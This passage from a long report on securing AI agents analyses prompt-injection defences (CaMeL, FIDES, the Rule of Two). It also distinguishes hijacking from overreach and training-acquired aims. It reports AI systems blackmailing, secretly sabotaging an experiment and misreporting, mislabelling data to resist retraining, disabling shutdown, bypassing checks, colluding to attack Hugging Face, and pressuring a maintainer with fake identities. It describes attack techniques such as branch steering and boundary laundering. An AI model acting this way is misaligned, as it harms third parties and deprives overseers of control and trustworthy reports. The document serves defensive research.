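Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested each defence separately, while commercial products usually combine several. They also aimed to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their results therefore don't imply that 90 percent of attacks on today's assistants would work. But they show that a defence that stops most attacks in a fixed test may still fail against a determined attacker.

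The 1,810 attacks OpenAI used were a fixed set, collected in competitions earlier in 2026 and not designed to defeat Astra, so the 8.5 percent figure could well be higher for an attacker who practised on Astra itself. OpenAI's automated tests are more demanding in this respect because GPT-Red adapts, but they cover only the kinds of attack that GPT-Red has learned to produce.

Claude Code's auto mode may be an example of the same gap. None of the attacks in Trajectory Labs' commissioned test succeeded against it, but SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) describes a different attack that reportedly succeeded 80 percent of the time. The SnipVote piece consists of AI-written summaries of a post by Willison, so it is weak evidence for the exact rate.

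### Legitimate instructions in documents and skills

Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text can make it worse at its job. A coding agent that installs a program has to follow the steps in the program's documentation, and a user may ask an assistant to fill in a form according to the notes at the top. Wallace and colleagues recognised that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be much less useful. But for browsing and tool use, they assumed for simplicity that the model should ignore every instruction in the results, so it had no web-page examples from which to learn when to comply.

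GPT-Red's training partly corrects this, because the defending model has to finish its task to earn the reward. OpenAI says it also tested for unnecessary refusals and found no loss of normal abilities. But it ran those tests itself, and users' documents may contain kinds of instructions that its scenarios don't.

Skills are harder still, because they belong neither with tool results nor with the user's messages in the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five ranks and notes that earlier published methods used only three or four. With more ranks, a developer could place skills below the user and above web pages, so that a skill could not override anything the user had said. But a ranking only helps when instructions conflict. A skill's instruction to back up files to a stranger's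 server contradicts nothing in the user's request, so the model has no higher-ranked instruction to follow instead.

Making the model more suspicious doesn't solve this either, because it may then refuse authorised actions too, as Opus 4.5 did in the Skill-Inject tests.

### Raising the cost of an attack

The case for relying on training is largely that it can deter attackers without stopping every attack, by making success take more effort than it is worth. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 0.69/*p* of them for an even chance of at least one success, where *p* is the model's failure rate. That is about 18 attempts at the 3.77 percent failure rate in OpenAI's automated tests, and about 330 at Astra's 0.21 percent. Someone who has to send 330 strange emails to one company will probably attract attention, and many attackers would choose an easier target.

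This argument is weaker when the attacker can reach many agents at once. If a million agents read the same web page and each has a 0.21 percent chance of obeying the instructions planted there, the attacker can expect about 2,100 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. Publishing the page costs almost nothing.

Attackers can also practise out of the victim's sight. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first refined its attacks on a simulation, then used them on the real machine. It got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An outsider would rarely have such a close copy of the target, but anyone can buy access to the models behind most commercial agents and practise on those, so the hundreds of failed attempts may never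 reach the victim.

The opposing view is that a defence that works only most of the time can't serve as a security boundary, a barrier that the rest of a system can rely on. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection however often an attacker tries, but training only makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions, and an attacker can search for the cases in which it fails. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if an attacker can break it in a day with a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

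The developers don't claim that training has created such a boundary. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem", and The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. Opus 5 and Astra have since lowered the published attack success rates considerably, which helps people whose agents sort newsletters or compare hotel prices. But if an agent can pay invoices or read a company's passwords, one successful attack may be enough to do serious damage. For these agents, the evidence favours limits that hold even when the model obeys a planted instruction, such as an access token that covers only one repository however many times an attacker tries.

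## Can system design limit the harm when the model obeys?

A designer can assume that an agent will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and limit what it can do next. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers a rule of thumb for deciding what to restrict: a planted instruction or the agent's own mistake can trigger any action the agent can take for its user.

The simplest restrictions confine the whole agent. More precise ones track each piece of data through a task and check where the agent is about to send it.

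### Sandboxes and outbound network restrictions

A sandbox typically uses the operating system to limit which files and programs an agent can access, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In Invariant Labs' experiment with Cursor, a planted instruction got the agent to read a private login key from the user's disk. If Cursor had run in a sandbox containing only the project folder, the agent couldn't have read the key.

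A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it, and a project folder often contains passwords that the program needs. A sandbox also has little control over what an agent does with its user's online accounts. The mail provider's computers send an email agent's messages, so from inside the sandbox, a theft looks like any other request to a permitted service.

Outbound network restrictions use software outside the agent to block its requests to any server that isn't on a list of permitted destinations. In the *Silent Egress* tests, the agent tried to leak data in every run, and such a list blocked every attempt.

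An agent can still leak data through a permitted service, because the list controls where a request goes, not who can read the data there. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An instruction planted in a report gets the agent to post a file of secrets as a public comment, much as the agent in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration published private data. The agent needs GitHub for its job, so GitHub is on the list and the comment goes through. A stricter rule could let the agent only read from GitHub, but its user would then have to do without its comments.

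### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three ingredients of data theft into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A.** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B.** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. Willison's list describes theft, while Meta's version also covers sabotage and fraud. If a task needs all three properties, the agent's actions must be approved by a person or some other reliable check.

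Meta describes three ways for an assistant that manages an inbox to comply. The assistant can read only mail from trusted senders, which removes A. It can work in a test environment with no real data, which removes B but makes it useless for a real inbox. Or it can write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. A research assistant that has to visit arbitrary websites can run its browser in a sandbox where the user isn't logged in to anything. If the assistant is hijacked, it then has no accounts to misuse, though it can still leak whatever the user typed into the request.

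An agent can also swap one property for another during a session. It might research a question on the open web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch has to be permanent because a planted instruction from the web may still be in the context window.

Meta says the rule doesn't address spam, false statements in an agent's answer or the agent's own mistakes. The rule is also coarse because it counts an agent's abilities but doesn't account for how the agent uses them. People want an email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the mailbox and replies, which requires all three properties. Under the rule, such an assistant has to keep asking for approval, which users often give out of habit.

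### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), tries to make these decisions for each action. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models, so that the one choosing the actions never reads outside content. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how the parts fit together.

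Suppose a user writes, "Send the meeting notes to Bob. His address is in the notes." An outsider has planted text in the notes, perhaps through an agenda a colleague pasted in. The text includes a false address for Bob and an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's latest payslip as well.

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The program opens the notes, gets Bob's address from them and emails the notes to that address.
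2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it opens the notes, it tags them with their source and with the people allowed to read them.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to the reading model and asks for Bob's address. The reading model believes the planted text and returns the false one. It has no tools, so it can't forward the payslip.
4. The interpreter stores the address with the tags of the notes it came from. The address therefore counts as untrusted.
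5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. A policy is a small function that looks at a call's values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. This one requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the notes. The false address isn't on the list, so the interpreter refuses to send.

Separating the two models stops the payslip command, because the program has no step for it and nothing in the notes can add one. Stopping the false address requires the tags and the policy, because the program would send the notes to whatever address came back. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a similar failure formally. In a two-model agent without tags, a planted instruction gets the reading model to quote private notes in a reply, and the program sends the reply. With tags, the reply counts as private because one of its inputs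 was private.

A poorly chosen policy can miss the attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example of an email policy that requires a trusted subject and body but allows an untrusted recipient. This policy would block the notes from being sent to Bob even at his real address, because outsiders' text makes the notes untrusted. But if the user had dictated a message such as "Meeting at 3pm", the policy would allow it to be sent to the false address.

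### What still passes

Suppose the user types Bob's real address and asks the agent to send him a summary of the notes. The plan is right, the address is trusted, and Bob is allowed to read the notes. Text planted in the notes can still get the reading model to write that the project has been cancelled, and Bob will receive that summary. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar case, in which an email contains an instruction to produce an empty summary. A policy could require the message to be trusted, but then the agent could never send even an accurate summary of outside text.

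An attacker can't add actions to the program the planning model wrote, but can still influence which of its actions run. For example, if the user asks the agent to cancel the meeting room when the notes say the meeting is off, an attacker can get the room cancelled by planting that claim in the notes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

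Refusals can leak information too. An attacker who can see the contents of a blocked request may learn something about the private notes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that it is harmless to show only which tool the interpreter refused to call.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) discusses two flaws in the CaMeL software that *The LLMbda Calculus* identified. CaMeL retries after some failures, and an attacker may learn something from the pattern of failures. The interpreter can also keep a value tagged as trusted when untrusted data determined it. For example, a program might set "urgent" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the notes contain a certain word. If the word is missing, the value stays "no" and counts as trusted, although the notes determined it. Better tracking could fix the second flaw, but it wouldn't prevent a false summary.

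### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments with attackers' goals hidden in the data that tools return. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original evaluation while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who cite the June 2025 version of the CaMeL paper, likewise describe its drawbacks as comparatively modest.

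Later tests support the earlier security results but show a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released CaMeL software and recorded no successes in 629 attacks. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a competing defence, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had an interest in that comparison, and another team might have completed more tasks with CaMeL by using a different model or setup.

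Peters-Gill and colleagues tested what happens when several agents work together and each runs CaMeL. In one demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinator used one agent to query a database and another to send messages. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

The coordinator's planning model never received the planted instruction, but its program put the summary, which contained the instruction, into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model received the planted instruction and added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. As with a prefilled-prompt link, the software presents an outsider's text as the user's own words.

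The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the paper's multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
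| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers turned off all policies, so these figures measure only the effect of separating planning from reading, not how well tags and policies stop a false address. Two older models account for most of the improvement in the average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show any benefit for it. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and the separation should matter more against attackers who adapt, because cleverer wording can't add a step to a program the planning model has already written.

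The researchers also used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, to measure how the designs affected task completion. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to settle its plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for a missing file. The planning model also needs to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add this to every tool description.

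Nikolaou and colleagues address a different problem with CaMeL, which can detect violations late. Suppose a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when its program reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of its possible paths and checks them against such rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

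These are research systems. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an undated article from a security vendor, says nobody has yet built a production-ready version of CaMeL.

### FIDES and the rules for combining data

Costa and colleagues describe Microsoft's FIDES, which is closer to everyday use. It uses information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels data and restricts where the data may go based on its labels. One label shows whether the data is trusted, and another shows who may read it.

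Labels combine by a strict rule. If one document has permitted readers *S*<sub>1</sub> and another has *S*<sub>2</sub>, then only people in both groups may read text based on both documents. The agent may send that text to a group of recipients *R* only if

*R* ⊆ *S*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>2</sub>.

The text also counts as untrusted if either document is untrusted.

Microsoft gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, only people with access to both may read what it writes, which leaves only Alex. The software therefore won't let the agent reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply could go out automatically.

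CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program at the start, but the planner in FIDES chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it under a name such as "email 1" and shows the planner only the name. The planner can pass the stored email to another tool, or send a question about it to a separate model that has no tools. The software can restrict the answer to yes or no before showing it to the planner.

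For example, a user might ask the agent to create a calendar event if any of the latest three emails requests a meeting. The planner receives only a yes or no, which is one bit and too little to contain an instruction. It then has the separate model extract the details and passes them to the calendar without reading them. A hostile email can still cause a false "yes" and an unwanted calendar event.

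Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies turned off. With policies turned on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. Only the policies stopped every attack. Hiding untrusted data mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under those policies, as the table of completed tasks shows.

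| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 8 percent compares FIDES with an ordinary agent under the same policies. FIDES's task completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel environment from 41 to 68 percent. But better models can't recover all the lost tasks, because FIDES blocks some of them by design. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as to schedule a payment, and an attacker could have written that file.

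The perfect security result is also partly due to the test setup. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company that labels its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. In the bug report example, the secrets file counts as private and the comment tool accepts only public data. A hijacked agent can still read the file, but FIDES then blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. A list of permitted servers couldn't have distinguished private data from public data.

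GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support, but users have to switch it on and it covers only some tools. GitHub's MCP server can now label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. This would block the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because an agent that has read both kinds can't post publicly. It is also less restrictive than Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session, since the agent can still work across several private repositories. But the "trusted" label can be wrong, because a private repository may contain text that someone copied from outside, and the software would trust any instruction planted in that text.

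### The work of writing policies

To connect an ordinary MCP server to Microsoft's experimental system, a developer must describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that an organisation with hundreds of such connections will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody reviews as a whole. It recommends rules that many tools can reuse, such as one that allows sharing only within the company.

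Microsoft says that Agent Framework treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label them. If that tool reads web pages, an instruction planted in a page is treated as trusted too, and the policies let it through. The opposite default would be safer but would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled every tool.

Strict rules also interrupt the user. Once Agent Framework's model has read one untrusted item, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that item from the context. Each time the rules block an action, the agent must either abandon the task or ask the user for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should judge these defences by autonomy, or how much an agent can do without human intervention. A system that blocks every attack by constantly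 asking its user would score poorly on that measure.

### Open-ended browsing

Planning in advance is especially hard for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because a website might unexpectedly show a cookie notice, a login page or an error. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planning model write out alternatives for situations that might arise. The resulting programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

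On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the adapted system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. The study counted a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeded, so someone who runs the agent once may see worse performance.

Branch steering is also a greater danger here. In one attack, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The planning model had included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but it can't tell whether a click at a given point on the screen will close a notice or open a hostile page. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and asking another model for a second opinion. Both checks can fail, and the researchers built attacks to get around each.

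### Skills on the trusted side

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the system prompt is trustworthy, and FIDES also trusts tool descriptions. But a skill's description is in the system prompt, and the planner has to read the skill's instructions to use them. A skill, a poisoned tool description and a prefilled-prompt link can therefore all reach the planner, which these designs are meant to protect.

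If a stranger ran the backup server that Skill-Inject's presentation skill uploads to, the planning model would write the upload into its program, and the interpreter would run it as part of a legitimate plan. A policy on who may read the files could still stop the upload, because the stranger wouldn't be a permitted reader. That policy wouldn't stop the ClawHub skill that steered users to its publisher's referral links, since the skill didn't need to send any private data to an outsider.

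Marking skills as untrusted would make them useless. As a compromise, the system could let the planner read a skill but restrict which tools the planner can call while using it. A presentation skill could then edit files but not contact a server, though a skill that sends email would still need access to an email tool.

The separation does help when a harmless-looking skill relies on a web page that later changes, as AIR's did. The planner wouldn't read the page, so new text there couldn't add a step to the program. A legitimate skill that requires the agent to follow a tool's online installation guide would fail for the same reason.

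## How does a hijacked agent differ from one with harmful goals of its own?

Suppose an assistant emails a company's payroll file to a stranger. The log would contain the same single call to the email tool whether an outsider had planted an instruction, the assistant had gone too far in trying to finish its user's task, or the model had acquired a harmful aim in training. But the fix depends on the cause. Designs such as CaMeL keep outside text away from the model that plans the agent's actions, which doesn't help if that model comes up with the harmful step itself.

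### Three causes of the same act

A hijacked agent gets its harmful aim from text written by an outsider. Like the compiler in Hardy's story of the confused deputy, it uses its authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have that authority.

An overreaching agent gets its aim from its user but pursues it by means the user would not accept, such as breaking into a computer to find an answer. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this "genie behavior".

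A misaligned agent acts on an aim it acquired in training rather than from its user or an outsider. Training includes the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text, and the later stages, in which developers reward good answers.

| | Hijacking | Overreach | Aim acquired in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the aim | An outsider's text | The assigned task | The model's training |
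| When the harm is likely to recur | When an agent reads the same text or something similar | When a task is very hard, impossible or vague about its limits | When a situation brings out the aim, with or without an attacker |
| Concealment | Usually because the attacker asked for it | When openness would get in the way of the task | When the aim conflicts with the agent's instructions |
| Main remedy | Keep the text out, or limit what the agent can do after reading it | Set clear limits and solvable tasks | Change the training and test the model in unfamiliar situations |

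Concealment is weak evidence of what caused an agent's behavior, because it occurs in all three columns. Invariant Labs' poisoned tool description included an instruction not to mention the stolen files, and in some of the cases below, agents hid their actions with no attacker involved.

Sometimes an agent does harm because its user wants it to. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, call this harmful compliance. In one of their simulations, the founder of a failing company tells an agent to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. The agent was not hijacked, because the instruction came from someone entitled to give it, so defences against outsiders would not have applied.

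### Experiments with no attacker

In 2025, Anthropic reported experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. Researchers had models from several companies act as agents in fictional workplaces, where the models could reach a goal or avoid a shutdown by unethical means. Some models blackmailed a user, though nobody had planted an instruction to do so. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a blackmail rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

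However, the researchers wrote the scenarios, and small details had large effects on the models' behaviour. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites later work by Hopman and colleagues, who removed a prompt instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 percent.

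In *Teaching Claude Why*, the research behind Anthropic's summary, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main problem was that safety training had covered too little agentic work. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When it acted as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on patterns from the general text it was trained on, which included science fiction about AI systems that behave badly.

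Two results support this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs behaving well, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. So a model can acquire a harmful tendency without any developer rewarding it.

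Lynch and colleagues found different failures in newer models. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment and its colleagues overrule it. In one run of this scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's approved data with zeros, so the training job ran normally but the intended change never happened. It then reported success and admitted the swap only when the project lead asked directly.

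Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in 1 of 20 runs. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though all ten sometimes stopped or changed the experiment without permission and told the team.

The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined those scenarios on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model's.

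### The UK AISI runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded overreach in a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from those of products on sale.

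| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions as part of one sustained effort. It tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

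AISI concludes that the agent did all this to solve the challenge. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI had assumed that well-trained models wouldn't need to be told to leave real people alone, so it gave no such instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, which may have encouraged more extreme methods. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

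It is also unclear how far the agent understood that its targets were real. AISI describes the evidence as mixed.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, during another cybersecurity test in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

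The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the required way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them, so they looked for a way to fool it.

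Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's earlier statement that the models had no malicious intent and acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". That fits the motive that Wijk and colleagues found, but many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope or unethical and joined anyway. The report's LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, mentions one agent that declined to take part.

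This incident was not hijacking in the usual sense, because no outsider gave the agents their aim. They began by overreaching as they tried to pass an assigned test. Training also contributed. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training reinforced the cheating. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

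The investigators agreed with OpenAI on a scope that left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

### Rerunning the task without the suspect content

An investigator can test for hijacking by repeating the task with and without the text that might have caused the harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats such comparisons as a central technique of what it calls model forensics, the study of why a model took a harmful action. For an email agent, the test could work as follows:

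1. Restore the agent's files, messages, memory and permissions to their state before the harmful act. Replace live services with simulated ones, so that no real email goes out.
2. Run the task many times with the suspect email in the inbox, since results vary from run to run.
3. Replace the email with a harmless one of similar length, change nothing else, and run the task the same number of times.
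4. Count the harmful runs in each condition.

Suppose the payroll assistant sends the file to the stranger in 40 of 50 runs that include a hostile email. The table shows three invented results for runs without the email.

| Harmful runs with the email | Harmful runs without it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | The email hijacked the agent |
| 40 of 50 | 12 of 50 | The email made the harm more likely, but the model or the task also causes it |
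| 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | The email made no noticeable difference |

Zero harmful runs in 50 without the email doesn't prove that the agent is safe without it, because the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Twelve in 50 is 24 percent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 37 percent, which is far too high to dismiss as chance. If about 12 of the 40 harmful runs with the email would have happened anyway, the email accounts for roughly the other 28, or 70 percent.

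If some runs are still harmful, the next step is to vary the task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the maths, so the likely cause was confusion about conflicting instructions.

In another case from the same post, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software and commit a file, but existing errors blocked the commit. In 13 percent of runs it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. The bypass rate fell as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which suggests the model was avoiding work. They then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It never chose the narrower review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly, so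 they found no substantial evidence that it was trying to deceive. They add that the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

### What a rerun cannot settle

The rate of a behavior can fall to zero when a document is changed, even if the document did not hijack the agent. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. One of the company's documents revealed that its main client used its product to watch and target an ethnic minority. The model disclosed such concerns to the investors in 65 percent of runs, and in none after the researchers replaced the document's contents with something mundane. The model was reacting to the facts in the document, which contained no planted instruction.

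Two further comparisons can show whether the agent acted on the email's instruction or on its information. The investigator can delete the instruction and keep the information. If the harm stops, the instruction was probably necessary for it. The investigator can also change the instruction, for example to ask for a calendar entry instead of the payroll file. An agent that obeys the new request as readily as the old one is following whatever the text tells it to do.

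Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to label whether another model had obeyed its operator. The correct label was always "non-compliant", because the other model had refused on ethical grounds. When the prompt stated that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of calls. When the prompt instead said this about "compliant" labels, errors fell to 3.3 percent. The difference came from a single sentence, which described how the labels would be used but did not tell the model to falsify them, so the model seems to have had its own preference about the training.

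The test can miss rare behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 1 of 35 runs for AISI, and at that rate 50 further runs would miss the behaviour about 23 percent of the time. One cause can also mask the effect of another. In Aditya and Gerson's study, removing the ethical content alone reduced disclosure from 65 to 35 percent, and the rate approached zero only when they removed several factors together. Moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect until they had removed some of the stronger factors.

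A clean result is also weak evidence about other situations. An agent might pursue a harmful aim only when it has a particular permission or expects nobody to check its work. It might also behave better because it recognises the rerun as a test. A faithful rerun is often impossible because nobody kept the files or the websites the agent used have since changed.

Reading a model's internal activity does not yet solve these problems. Anthropic asked AI investigators to judge whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The investigators that also had tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

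### When the causes mix

An outsider's instruction can outlast the message that delivered it. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) lists retrieved memory, messages and tool results among the channels for planted instructions. Suppose the hostile email in the example had also made the assistant save a note to send payroll files to that address. If investigators remove the email but leave the note, the assistant may still act harmfully in 12 of 50 runs, and the model may appear to be at fault. Clearing the memory may reduce that number to zero. Anything else the attacker changed, such as the schedule that kept AgentForger's agent running, may mislead investigators in the same way.

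An outsider can also exploit a tendency the model already has. Someone who knew how Kimi K2.5 reacts to evidence of abuses could plant a false report in a company's files and wait for the company's agent to warn the investors. The report would contain no command, so a filter for planted instructions would have nothing to find. The report also wouldn't count as an injection under Siu and colleagues' definition, which requires an instruction in the text.

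In such a case, the outsider and the model both contribute to the harm. Running the same files through another model can help show how much depends on the model. DeepSeek v3.2 never disclosed the concerns in Aditya and Gerson's test, so the document alone was not enough to cause disclosure. Removing the false report would stop that attack, but the model would keep the same tendency and someone else could exploit it.

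The outsider who hijacks an agent can also be another agent. In the AISI runs, an agent tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. If a developer's coding agent had obeyed, it would have been hijacked by an agent that was overreaching. The agent also left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents in the same evaluation found and used.

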